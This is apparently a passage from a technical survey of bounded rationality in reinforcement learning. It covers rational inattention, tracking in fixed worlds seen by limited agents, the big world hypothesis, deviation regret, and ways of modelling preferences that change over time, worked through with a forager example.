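For a single choice, a limit and a price lead to the same behaviour, since every limit has a corresponding price. To find that behaviour, take one state and treat the average frequencies as fixed. Shifting a little probability from action a to action b changes the expected reward in proportion to r(s, b) − r(s, a). It also changes the information cost, in proportion to λ times the difference between log[π(b | s)/p(b)] and log[π(a | s)/p(a)]. At the best policy no shift helps, so r(s, a) − λ log[π(a | s)/p(a)] must be equal for all the actions the agent uses. Rearranging gives the choice rule:

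$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} p(b)\,e^{r(s,b)/\lambda}}$$

The probability of an action in a given state is proportional to p, its average frequency over all states, times an exponential of its value. Although p depends on the policy, the rule can be derived as if p were fixed, because measuring the penalty against any other frequencies would make it higher, and so small changes in p have almost no effect on the penalty. One can find p by guessing it, applying the rule, averaging the resulting probabilities over the states and repeating.

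The forager chooses each patch half the time on average, so the average frequencies cancel out. Its success rate is e^w/(1 + e^w), where w = 1/λ is the weight on reward in the exponential.

| Weight on reward (1/λ) | Success rate | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.94 |

A weight of 2 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.35 per bit of information. The forager finds berries 88% of the time and loses 0.16 to the penalty, for a net reward of 0.72. Guessing would earn it 0.5, and gathering enough information to be certain would earn it 0.65. The best policy therefore makes mistakes 12% of the time. In a standard MDP, choosing at random never helps, but *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) shows that when information carries a penalty, the best way of gathering it necessarily makes choices random.

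### Habit as a default

The average frequencies matter once one layout is more likely than the other. Suppose the patches swap with probability 0.3, there is no free cue, and the forager can get information at the same penalty per bit. It goes back to yesterday's patch on 76% of days. It finds the berries 96% of the time when they are still there, but only 70% of the time when they have moved. Its overall success rate is still 88%, but it now uses only 0.35 bits per choice, because yesterday's layout is a good first guess. If the swap probability falls to 0.1, the forager stops looking, since going back without looking succeeds 90% of the time.

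In a POMDP, free information could never make the forager worse off. Here, the forager ignores some available information because using it would take more effort than it is worth, and an observer might mistake the resulting habit for a failure to notice that information.

The average frequencies also solve an old problem with choice rules based on exponentials. Maćkowiak and colleagues recount an example from the economist Gérard Debreu, in which commuters choose a train or a bus with equal probability, and the bus company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. The ordinary exponential rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third, which wrongly implies that the new bus would draw commuters away from the train. A rationally inattentive commuter has no reason to distinguish the buses, so the probability of taking the train stays at one half.

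Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a similar rule from different assumptions. They assume that the cost of moving from one state of knowledge to another depends only on probabilities, is higher for rarer outcomes, and adds up over successive steps. The cost must therefore be proportional to the negative logarithm of a probability. Their agent starts from a given distribution over actions and incurs a cost for departing from it. Its best policy again multiplies the starting probabilities by an exponential of value.

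In their model, though, the starting distribution, or default, is fixed in advance and need not match the agent's average behaviour. If the forager's default is a coin toss and its weight on reward is 2, it succeeds 88% of the time even when swaps have a probability of only 0.1. It takes in information yet does worse than it would by returning to yesterday's patch, which requires no new information. A fixed default makes sense for an agent with built-in tendencies, while mutual information describes one whose habits have already adapted to its world.

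Neither approach determines the exchange rate between information and reward, so the modeller has to supply it or estimate it from behaviour. Ortega and Braun point out that a coin, a door and a train can each store one bit by facing one way or the other, but turning a train around takes far more energy than turning over a coin.

Tishby and Polani extend the idea to sequences of decisions. They note that the best policy for an MDP may require more information than a simple organism or a minimal robot can process. They use a recursion like the Bellman equation to compute the information needed to specify all the agent's future decisions, and trade this off against the expected future reward. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe cases in which an agent should attend to facts that do not affect its current reward but help predict what will matter later.

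An agent too limited to read everything in front of it seems unlikely to solve the harder problem of choosing what to read. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory describes people as if they had solved this problem, and that people may have found a good strategy through experience or evolution. They expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions, such as a recruiter reading hundreds of CVs, and badly for a driver when the car in front bursts a tyre. This defence is reasonable, but it means the theory leaves out the effort of finding the strategy.

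### Is mutual information the right cost?

The case for mutual information comes from coding theory. If an agent can ask any yes-or-no questions and arranges them efficiently over many decisions, the average number it needs is proportional to the mutual information. This condition is strong, but experiments can test whether people behave as if it held.

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people a screen of red and blue balls and paid them according to whether their choice suited the number of red ones. Nothing was hidden and there was no time limit, so anyone could have earned the maximum by counting, but in general people didn't. They did adjust their attention to what was at stake. In one experiment, offering an extra option made people choose an existing option more often. Rational inattention can explain this, because a new option may make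 it worthwhile to look, and someone who looks may find that an option they had been ignoring is the best. Fluctuating tastes or a fixed amount of noise in perception can't produce this effect.

When Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct answer, 81% of subjects showed no significant departure from the general theory, in which people weigh the benefit of information against some cost. The narrower theory that measures this cost by mutual information fit the data less well. With two equally likely answers, it implies that doubling the reward squares the odds of being right. A forager that is right 88% of the time has odds of about 7.4 to 1, so doubling the value of berries should raise its odds to 55 to 1, or 98%. People typically responded less strongly than this. Caplin and Dean found the same in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*.

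The choice rule also implies that rewards are the only feature of a state that affects errors. If 51 red balls and 60 red balls call for the same answer and pay the same, people should be wrong equally often in both cases. But people found it much easier to tell 60 from 50 than to tell 51 from 50. This is a serious failure for the theory because no value of λ can fix it. The journal version (Dean and Neligh, 2023) kept both negative findings.

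Hébert and Woodford (2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, propose information costs that are higher for telling similar states apart. These costs fit perceptual experiments better than mutual information does. Their earlier paper, *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, showed that an agent gathering evidence gradually can behave as if its information cost were based on mutual information. Gradual sampling can also lead to other costs, so this result doesn't single out mutual information.

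Another criticism of mutual information is that it assigns too low a cost to certainty. With two equally likely layouts, one look that is right 88% of the time costs 0.47 bits, while perfect knowledge costs 1 bit, about twice as much. Yet no finite number of such looks would give certainty. *The Cost of Information* (2018) proposes a cost based on likelihood ratios, under which two independent looks cost twice as much as one. It notes that Sims meant mutual information to measure the effort of processing information, and that the strange results arise when economists use it for the cost of producing information.

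*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) identifies a different gap in the standard measure. Suppose the forager has to learn which patch has the berries and which of two paths leads to each patch. Its choice of path may be unrelated to either fact alone and depend only on the combination. The standard measure then counts at most one bit, although the forager may have had to learn two separate facts. The paper applies separate penalties to learning about the state (where the berries are) and learning about the options (where the paths lead).

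Some evidence favours mutual information. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, found that people tend to favour actions they take often, even when this means ignoring part of the state. This tendency was stronger when the same action was best in many states, and it grew as people had more to remember. One would expect these effects from the average action frequencies in the choice rule.

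These results fit together fairly well if mutual information describes the effort of storing and using facts better than the effort of perceiving them. Maćkowiak and colleagues take a similar view of the ball experiments. If the screen had shown the number of balls of each colour, 51 and 49 would have been as easy to judge as 90 and 10. Mutual information ignores similarity, so it is probably the wrong measure for a camera that can't distinguish two similar shapes. Economists still use the rule, and *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets the effort per unit of information vary with circumstances, since clearly organised information is easier to use.

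### Learning agents that pay for information

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the reward of an agent that learns by trial and error. (This is the cognitive scientist Chris R. Sims, not the economist.) At every step the agent subtracts λ log[π(a | s)/p(a)] from its reward, where p is a running average of its own recent behaviour. It learns from the reduced reward by SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next.

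Wu and Sims tested the model on two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a path along a cliff. The agent always sees its exact position, so the only limit is on how much of that information it uses. Agents with a larger penalty for using information had simpler policies and collected less reward. If reaction time rises with the information a decision requires, as Wu and Sims assume, the agents respond quickly in most squares and slow down near holes and on the path above the cliff. That prediction is plausible for people too, but they didn't compare it with human data.

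Wu and Sims also trained agents on 20 versions of each world in turn, moving the hazards every 100 attempts. Agents with a small penalty for taking in information did well by the end of each version, but their performance dropped sharply when the hazards moved. Agents with a larger penalty had smaller drops, which Wu and Sims interpret as greater robustness to change. But the larger the penalty, the less agents learned about each version and the lower their rewards were by the end of it, so they had less reward to lose when the hazards moved. At very high penalties, performance sometimes even rose after a switch, which Wu and Sims attribute to agents learning so slowly that they were still improving when the hazards moved.

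## Why a fixed world can look changeable to a limited agent

Wu and Sims changed their grid worlds by moving the hazards. A world with fixed laws can also seem to change if the agent's summary of its history leaves out part of the state.

Suppose the forager's patches swap overnight with probability 0.1 in calm spells and 0.9 in windy ones. Each spell has a 2% chance of ending each night, so spells last 50 days on average. The layout and the wind together make four states whose transition probabilities never change, and a forager that could feel the wind would find berries on 90% of days. This forager can't feel the wind from the burrow where it sleeps, knows nothing about wind, and remembers only where the berries were yesterday.

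For weeks, going back to yesterday's patch works on 90% of days. Then, without warning, it works on only 10% of days, again for weeks. As far as the forager can tell, the rules have changed. In the long run, the berries stay put on half of all nights. A forager that averages everything it has seen will arrive at this figure, which is correct but doesn't help it decide whether to go back to yesterday's patch.

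The agent would do better to assume that last night was like the night before. If the berries stayed put the night before last, it goes back to yesterday's patch, and if they moved, it tries the other one. Within a spell, this works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Allowing for changes in the wind, it works on 81% of days.

### Converging and tracking

The forager that averages everything converges on a solution, while the one that relies on recent nights tracks a moving one. Both can use the same formula. Let p be the forager's estimate of the chance that the berries stay put, and let x be 1 if they stayed last night and 0 if they moved. After each night, the forager updates its estimate:

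$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\,(x - p)$$

If the step size α is 1 after the first night, 1/2 after the second, 1/3 after the third and so on, p is the plain average and settles at 0.5. If α stays constant, recent nights count for more and p never settles. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) describes the trade-off between responsiveness and noise. It also notes that the problem arises in a fixed environment when the agent is still improving its policy, because the value of the current policy changes whenever the policy does.

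The table below shows the trade-off for the forager. The middle column gives the number of nights after a change in the wind before p, on average, crosses 0.5 and the forager changes its behaviour. The last column gives the standard deviation of p during a long spell.

| Step size α | Nights to adjust | Noise in p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 0.03 |

With a step size of 1, the forager assumes each night will be like the one before, so a single odd night misleads it. A step size of 0.02 is so small that the forager is still adjusting to the wind when the wind is about to change again.

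Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) argued in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that tracking can matter even when the problem itself doesn't change, contrary to the common view. They constructed a simple stationary problem on which tracking can do better than any algorithm that converges, and found the same in computer Go. Although the rules of Go never change, a program whose evaluation is too simple to fit every position can adjust it to the positions at hand. Letting an algorithm learn its own step size had a dramatic long-term effect on the tracking problem, but only a small one on a similar problem where the learner could converge.

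### The big world hypothesis

The forager's difficulty would disappear if it could feel the wind. Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024 that many agents have no such remedy. Their big world hypothesis, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes, holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. If so, the agent's summary will always lack something relevant, whatever the agent adds to it, and the agent will always have to choose what to keep and what to forget.

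*Embedded Agency* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by logic alone. An agent that is part of its environment must be smaller than the environment, so it can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. This is a problem for belief states, because Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules some of them out, and this agent can't store even one accurate, detailed description of its world.

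The hypothesis matters only if the parts of the world that the agent leaves out affect its rewards. A program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn about the game, even though the program is much smaller than the universe.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. On that view, neural networks tend towards simple explanations of their data and should converge on a smaller range of solutions as they grow. An agent trained on a wide enough range of simulated worlds might then find the function that generates reality and need no further training after release. The two hypotheses rest on opposite assumptions about how far the world can be compressed, and neither follows from the mathematics of decision processes.

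Behdin and colleagues offer evidence from commercial systems that keep learning after release. The ride company Lyft began using such a system in 2021 to match drivers with passengers, and it brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, updates its model with new data every two hours or less. It cut the number of suggestions by 21%, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These results suggest that tracking can help, but they don't show why. Demand for rides really changes with the season and the time of day, so Lyft would have had reason to keep learning even in a small world.

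### What it means never to stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a reinforcement learning problem continual if none of the best agents can stop learning. They define learning relative to a set of behaviours called an agent basis. The agent's learning rule uses the history so far to pick which of these behaviours to follow next. An agent can stop learning if, after some possible history, it acts like one particular member of the basis forever, whatever happens next.

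Suppose the basis contains two behaviours, "go back to yesterday's patch" and "try the other patch". The forager that expects last night to have been like the night before keeps switching between them, so it never stops learning. But its rule can be stated more simply as "go where the berries were two days ago". That is yesterday's patch if the berries stayed put between then and yesterday, and the other patch if they moved. If the basis includes this behaviour, the forager has nothing to learn.

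Abel and colleagues recognise that whether an agent "never stops learning" depends on the chosen basis, which sets what counts as a single behaviour. They prove that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that don't contain the agent but whose members it can be described as searching through. In practice a designer often has a natural basis in mind, such as all the possible settings of a neural network's weights, but the description still depends on that choice.

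*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) avoids choosing a basis by putting everything the agent has learned into its agent state. A bounded agent has a finite set of agent states, a starting state, a fixed rule for updating its state and a fixed policy that depends on that state. Learning is movement from one agent state to another. Since the rule and the policy never change, convergence can't mean that they have stopped changing, so the paper proposes two other meanings.

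In one sense, an agent's behaviour has converged once the smallest number of states needed to reproduce everything it might do from then on stops falling. This number never rises and can't fall below 1, so it must eventually stop falling. If an agent repeatedly faces the same choice and settles on one way of making it, the number falls to 1. If an agent settles on a memoryless policy in an MDP, it ends up needing at most one state per observation.

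The other concerns performance. Let v(h) be the agent's expected future performance after history h. Suppose that after a further stretch of experience h′ the agent is back in the same agent state. The distortion from time t is the largest difference in performance between such visits:

$$\delta_t = \sup_{h,\,h'} \left| v(h) - v(hh') \right|$$

Here h covers at least t steps. Dong and colleagues compared the values of actions after histories that the agent confuses. This measure applies the same idea to the agent's own prospects. Like theirs, it never increases, so it approaches a limit. In an MDP, the limit is zero for any bounded agent that always stores its latest observation, but it can be positive for a Q-learning agent that lumps observations together.

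The forager that goes where the berries were two days ago always needs four states, one for each combination of the last two days' layouts, so its behaviour has converged from the start. Its distortion, measured by discounted reward, still never reaches zero. Suppose the berries stayed put on the most recent night it knows about. Its next visit succeeds with probability 0.88 if they had also stayed put every night for the month before, but only 0.25 if they had moved every night that month, even though the forager's memory is the same in both cases.

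So this forager has converged in behaviour, but by the earlier definition, with the two-member basis, it never stops learning. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* also proves that an agent's behaviour and performance can converge at different times, in either order.

### Limiting the agent's capacity

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, measure an agent's size in units of information. Their agent only makes predictions. It observes X at each step and keeps an agent state U, and its capacity c limits the mutual information between that state and the history H:

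$$I(H_t; U_t) \le c$$

The agent's error is the average gap between its forecast of the next observation and the forecast it could have made from the whole history. The paper sets two requirements for a simulated world that could test such agents.

The first is that extra capacity should keep helping. In a "k-complex" world, the lowest possible error is proportional to 1/c^k, so when k is 1, doubling the capacity always halves the error. In existing tests, the benefit of extra capacity soon fades. The second is that the best agent with any finite capacity should never stop learning. For this, the paper defines what it means for a world to be non-stationary with respect to a particular agent:

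$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} I(X_{t+1};\, X_{t+2:\infty} \mid U_t) > 0$$

In words, the next observation keeps providing information about later ones that the agent's state doesn't already contain. Kumar and colleagues want worlds in which the amount of this new information would fall to zero for an agent that remembered everything, but stays positive for every agent with limited memory. Many standard tests don't meet this condition. In Permuted MNIST, for example, researchers periodically scramble the pixels in images of handwritten digits, and even a perfect memory of the past wouldn't reveal the next scramble.

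The definition is broader than its name suggests. Patches that swap with probability 0.1 in full view of the forager are a textbook stationary process. Yet seeing today's layout reduces uncertainty about tomorrow's by 0.21 bits, even for a forager that remembers every earlier day. The definition therefore makes this world non-stationary with respect to every agent, including one with unlimited memory. The condition is met whenever new observations keep improving predictions, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that has to revise what it knows about the world from one that only has to note where the berries are today.

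The paper also divides an agent's error into two parts. "Forgetting" is the information about the future that the agent loses when it updates its state. "Implasticity" is the information about the future that an observation contains but the agent fails to take in. Losing information that has no bearing on the future doesn't count as forgetting. An agent that stops updating its state forgets nothing more, but its implasticity never goes away if the world is non-stationary with respect to that agent.

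Kumar and colleagues used Rule 110 to illustrate how a fixed law can appear to change. The rule updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell is on at the next step unless it and both its neighbours were on, or it and its right-hand neighbour were both off. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if the row is infinite. The experiment used 32 cells joined in a ring, of which the agent saw 16. Hidden cells directly affect only the visible cells at the edges, but their influence can spread inwards by one cell per step, so it can reach every visible cell after eight steps.

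Neural networks predicted the visible cells 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps ahead. As this distance grew, the world appeared more changeable and the predictions got worse. At the longer distances, doubling a network's capacity roughly halved its error. Some networks lost the ability to learn during training unless the training method pulled their weights back towards their starting values.

This supports the idea that partial observation alone can make a simple, deterministic world demanding. The test isn't quite clean, though, because some of the novelty came from restarts and not from the rule. A ring of 32 cells must eventually repeat itself, so the researchers restarted it from a new pattern every 100 steps.

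### Putting the agent inside its world

Lewandowski, a co-author of that paper, later co-wrote a criticism of its approach, *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025). The newer paper argues that a limit on information is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. It adds that any imposed limit can seem arbitrary and rules out making the agent larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. It replaces the imposed limit with one that follows from the agent being part of its environment.

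The environment can carry out any computation, and the same local rule applies everywhere in it. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite region of such a world, with cells that serve as inputs, outputs or internal memory. Because the region is finite, it can't produce some behaviours, such as a cycle with more steps than the region has internal states. The environment will be larger than the agent no matter how large a designer makes the agent.

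That limits the agent but gives it no reason to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore propose an objective called interactivity. If b stands for the agent's inputs and outputs, its interactivity over the next T steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

K is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence when given the agent's past as input. A forager that always goes left scores close to zero, because a very short program produces its future. One that chooses by coin toss every day also scores close to zero, because knowing its past doesn't make the program for its future shorter. A forager that once made up a random routine of a thousand left and right turns, and is about to repeat it, scores about a thousand bits.

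The highest interactivity an agent can achieve provably grows with its capacity. No program can compute K in general, so in practice interactivity is estimated by comparing two copies of a predictor. One stays frozen while the other keeps learning over the agent's next few steps, and the score is the amount by which learning reduces the squared prediction errors.

The experiments had no outside world. Each agent saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and planned 10 steps ahead. Its policy was a neural network with up to four layers. Networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, and adding layers raised their scores considerably. Networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear design, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the training method may partly explain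 the collapse, since planning 10 steps with four layers is like training a 40-layer network, which tends to be unstable.

They also prove that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This follows largely from the definition of the score, which measures the benefit of learning and is therefore zero for a predictor that stops learning. The theorem doesn't show that a forager seeking berries has to keep learning. They speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity also has the capacity to learn other behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, but they don't test this. So far, the experiment is better evidence about which networks can keep adapting than about how large the world is.

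### Two dogmas to drop

If the best agents never finish learning, a theory built around finished policies may address the wrong problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, calls for dropping two of its three dogmas entirely. One is treating learning as a search for a solution. The other is the "environment spotlight", the habit of modelling environments in detail and agents hardly at all. The field has a standard model of an environment, the MDP, but none of an agent. However, the paper's detailed discussion calls for balancing the focus on environments rather than rejecting it completely.

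They keep one dogma, the reward hypothesis, with reservations. It holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. This is true only of preferences that meet five conditions, one of which is that the agent can rank any two outcomes. That may be too much to ask when choosing between, say, justice and happiness.

*Three Dogmas* suggests thinking of learning as adaptation rather than as finding a solution. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, complain that it never defines adaptation concretely. They take a definition from evolutionary algorithms, which combines improvement towards a known goal with an open-ended search for novelty. That search keeps any variation that meets a minimum standard for survival. This definition is concrete enough to program, but a standard that an agent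 either meets or fails can't show which of two surviving foragers eats better. The definition therefore doesn't settle how to measure progress when there is no solution to reach, which *Three Dogmas* also leaves open.

### Judging an agent by the situations it meets

Bowling and Elelimy propose an answer that begins by replacing the MDP with a history process, in which the probability of the next observation can depend in any way on the entire history and the latest action. This process has no built-in states, and no situation is guaranteed to recur.

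The agent has three parts. A fixed function S sorts histories into a finite number of agent states. A set Π contains the policies the agent can use, each of which chooses actions based on the agent state. A learning rule σ uses the full history to pick a policy from Π, possibly at random. The agent follows that policy for one step, and then σ picks again.

To judge the agent, they consider a deviation φ, a systematic change to its choice of policy. A simple kind of deviation replaces whatever the agent picks with one fixed policy. The deviation regret over T steps is

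$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(G_t(\phi(\sigma)) - G_t(\sigma)\bigr), \qquad G_t(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\bigl[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H} r_{t+H} \mid h_t\bigr]$$

Here G_t is the discounted reward the agent expects over the next H steps, given the history h_t it has actually experienced. At each step t, the formula takes the difference between this reward with the deviation and without it, and then averages these differences over all steps. Discounting restarts at every t, so late situations count as much as early ones. If the regret approaches zero for every deviation in some set, the agent is "hindsight rational" with respect to that set.

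Suppose that H is 0 for the forager in the world of calm and windy spells, so that only the current day's reward counts, and that its agent state is yesterday's layout. If it always goes back to yesterday's patch, it succeeds on 50% of days, as would every other policy based on yesterday's layout alone. Its regret therefore approaches zero, although it never learns anything. If its agent state contained the last two days' layouts, its set of policies would include going where the berries were two days ago, and its regret for not doing so would be 0.31 a day. The less an agent remembers, the weaker the standard its regret is measured against. However, Bowling and Elelimy want regret to vanish in every environment, and always going back would fail that test in a world where the patches swap every night.

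They consider three objections. The first is that nobody can know what a deviation would have earned, since the agent never made it. They reply that the agent can estimate this from its own record if it acts randomly enough that it sometimes takes each action the deviation would have taken. It then gives extra weight to occasions when it happened to do what the deviation makes more likely. This works in principle, but the weights multiply from step to step, so estimates over a long horizon may be very noisy. Acting at random also lowers the agent's reward.

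The second objection is that an agent that had always followed the deviation would have ended up in different situations. Bowling and Elelimy accept this and deliberately leave those situations out. They measure how much the agent would prefer the deviation in the situations it actually reached, counting the deviation's effects only over the next H steps. In Dong and colleagues' service station, where one slow service drives customers away, fast service would look like a waste of 50 cents over a short horizon. The regret for serving slowly appears only if H is long enough for the station's reputation to recover.

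The third objection, which Bowling and Elelimy call fair, is that deviation regret can't rank agents. Agents with different histories face different situations, so a lower regret doesn't make one of them better. For example, a forager might cross a river on its first day, be unable to return, and find nothing to eat on the other side. Every policy then earns zero, so its average regret approaches zero, while a well-fed forager that makes occasional mistakes keeps a positive regret. Bowling and Elelimy think a partial ordering may be possible, and accept that benchmarks may still have to use expected discounted reward. Deviation regret can measure how well an agent acts in the situations it reaches, but judging whether it should have avoided them requires another measure.

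### Is a partially observable MDP enough?

A POMDP can already describe a fixed world that looks changeable to a limited agent. Any history process becomes a POMDP if the hidden state is the complete history and the agent sees only the latest observation. The number of states is then infinite. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* notes that its general environment model can express the same problems as an infinite-state POMDP. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that their embedded agent also faces a POMDP.

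The world of calm and windy spells needs only four hidden states. A forager that knew the probabilities could update its belief about the wind every day by the usual formula. It could keep the same model and policy from the first day on, even though an observer might say that it was tracking a changing world.

The definition of a POMDP doesn't specify how much the agent can remember, which policies it can represent, or what to compare it with when it can't attain the best policy. One can add these without giving up the model, much as Dong and colleagues added an agent state to a world of any complexity. One can also drop the assumptions that Bowling and Elelimy object to, such as a finite number of states or the ability to return to any earlier situation, and that matters more than which of the two names we use for the environment.

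## Representing and planning with preferences that change

A POMDP with enough hidden states can describe a world that only appears to change, but it still has a single reward function. A forager that wants berries one day and nuts the next fits this model only if the state includes its current taste. Whether this is the right fix depends on what has changed, because people use "preference change" to mean at least four different things.

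An agent may still be learning what it likes. A forager that has never eaten a nut may try one and seek out nuts from then on. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot called this adaptive utility in the 1970s. Their consumer has a fixed utility function but doesn't know all of it, and learns more by consuming things. In a POMDP, the forager's taste for nuts is a hidden part of the state that never changes, and each bite gives the forager an observation about that taste.

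Preferences can change with bodily needs. A forager will walk a long way for berries when it is hungry but not when it is full. If the state includes hunger, one reward function can give the value of a meal at every level of hunger, and the forager can accept that function whether it is hungry or full.

An agent's ranking of two rewards may change when both are delayed by the same amount. A forager may prefer 10 berries today to 15 tomorrow, yet prefer 15 berries in six days to 10 in five. This happens because its discount rate is higher for short delays than for long ones, not because its taste for berries changes.

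Finally, an agent's values may change. At fifty, a patient may care most about living a long time, and at eighty about comfort, even if nothing they learned in between would have changed their mind at fifty.

We can tell these cases apart by asking the agent today, and again next week, to rank two complete plans that give a date for every meal. Hunger doesn't change the ranking, since even a full forager can agree that it should eat when it is hungry. A forager that has just discovered nuts may change its ranking, but only because it knows more. Delay-dependent discounting and real changes in what the agent values can reverse the ranking even if the agent learns nothing, in which case the earlier and later agent disagree about what to do.

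Preference changes also differ in whether the agent's actions affect them. Drift is a change they don't affect, such as a craving for nuts that comes every autumn. Induced change is one they do affect, such as a craving that grows with each nut eaten. An agent can seek or avoid an induced change, but it can only prepare for drift.

### A dated reward or a preference parameter

The simplest way to represent a changing preference is to give the reward function a date, so that r_t(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s on day t. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the transition probabilities and the discount factor vary with the date as well. A policy is then a list of rules, one for each date, and a version of the Bellman equation links each day's values to the next day's:

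$$V_t^{*}(s) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t(s,a,s') + \gamma_{t+1}(s,a,s')\, V_{t+1}^{*}(s') \,\right]$$

Some deterministic policy of this kind is optimal if rewards stay within fixed limits and those far enough in the future count for almost nothing. Individual discount factors can exceed 1, which Chen and Allen compare to Japan's eight years of negative interest rates. In a small grid world whose rules changed over time, ordinary Q-learning failed to find the best route, but algorithms adapted to the time-dependent model found it.

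Making the reward depend on the date is equivalent to adding the date to the state. Because dates don't repeat, the agent sees each enlarged state only once unless the problem restarts. This kind of reward function also changes on a fixed schedule, so it can't describe a preference that changes at random or in response to what the agent does.

A preference parameter, written θ, can describe both. It determines which reward function is in force, so the reward becomes r(s, a, θ). The enlarged state is the pair (s, θ), and a second transition rule G describes how the preferences move:

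$$P(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a) = P(s' \mid s,a)\; G(\theta' \mid \theta,s,a)$$

Preference change is drift if the transition function G depends only on the old preference parameter θ, and induced if G also depends on the agent's action or that action's effect on the state s. The forager with the alternating taste needs four enlarged states, one for each combination of two layouts and two tastes, and it can return to them repeatedly. However, the modeller has to list the possible preferences in advance, and if the agent can't observe its own θ, the problem becomes a POMDP.

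Induced change also brings out a choice that the modeller makes when adding θ to the state. Suppose the berry patch is empty half the time and the nut patch is always full. A forager that wants berries earns 0.5 a day, for a discounted total of 5. One day of eating nuts would earn it nothing but would make it prefer nuts for good. It would then earn 1 on every later day, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best policy in the enlarged MDP is therefore to convert. By the forager's present taste, though, that plan is worth nothing, because it includes no more berries. The two answers come from different sums:

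$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,\theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,\theta_0)$$

Using θ_t in the sum scores each meal by the forager's taste when it eats that meal, and ordinary planning methods apply. Using θ_0 scores every meal by today's taste, but tomorrow's forager will replace θ_0 with its own taste and may then reject the plan. The dynamic-reward MDP model does not specify which such sum to use.

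### When one fixed reward is enough

None of this is necessary if a single reward function can represent the agent's preferences. Several authors have worked out exactly when one can, starting from how the agent ranks possible histories and lotteries that pick a history by chance.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions for an agent's ranking of lotteries over histories. The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its ranking has no cycles. If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it assigned each history a number, called its utility, and maximised average utility.

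Real preferences can fail even the first condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Kay considers neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. If she considered them equally good, adding a seventh day to the holiday would make her prefer it, but it doesn't.

The four conditions alone don't guarantee a useful reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) observes that one could always define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far. But that reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

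A fifth condition therefore has to limit how much the past matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start with memorylessness, which requires that two plans beginning in the same state keep their ranking whatever came before. The utility of a step t followed by a future τ must then have the form

$$u(t\cdot\tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$$

where m(t) is a positive multiplier. Suppose a forager burns its tongue and enjoys every later meal half as much. It still ranks those meals in the same order, so memorylessness holds, with a multiplier of 0.5 for the burn. Yet no plain sum of rewards can represent its preferences unless the state records the burn. For a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger condition, additivity, under which the past changes neither the order nor the strength of preferences about the future. The multiplier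 is then always 1.

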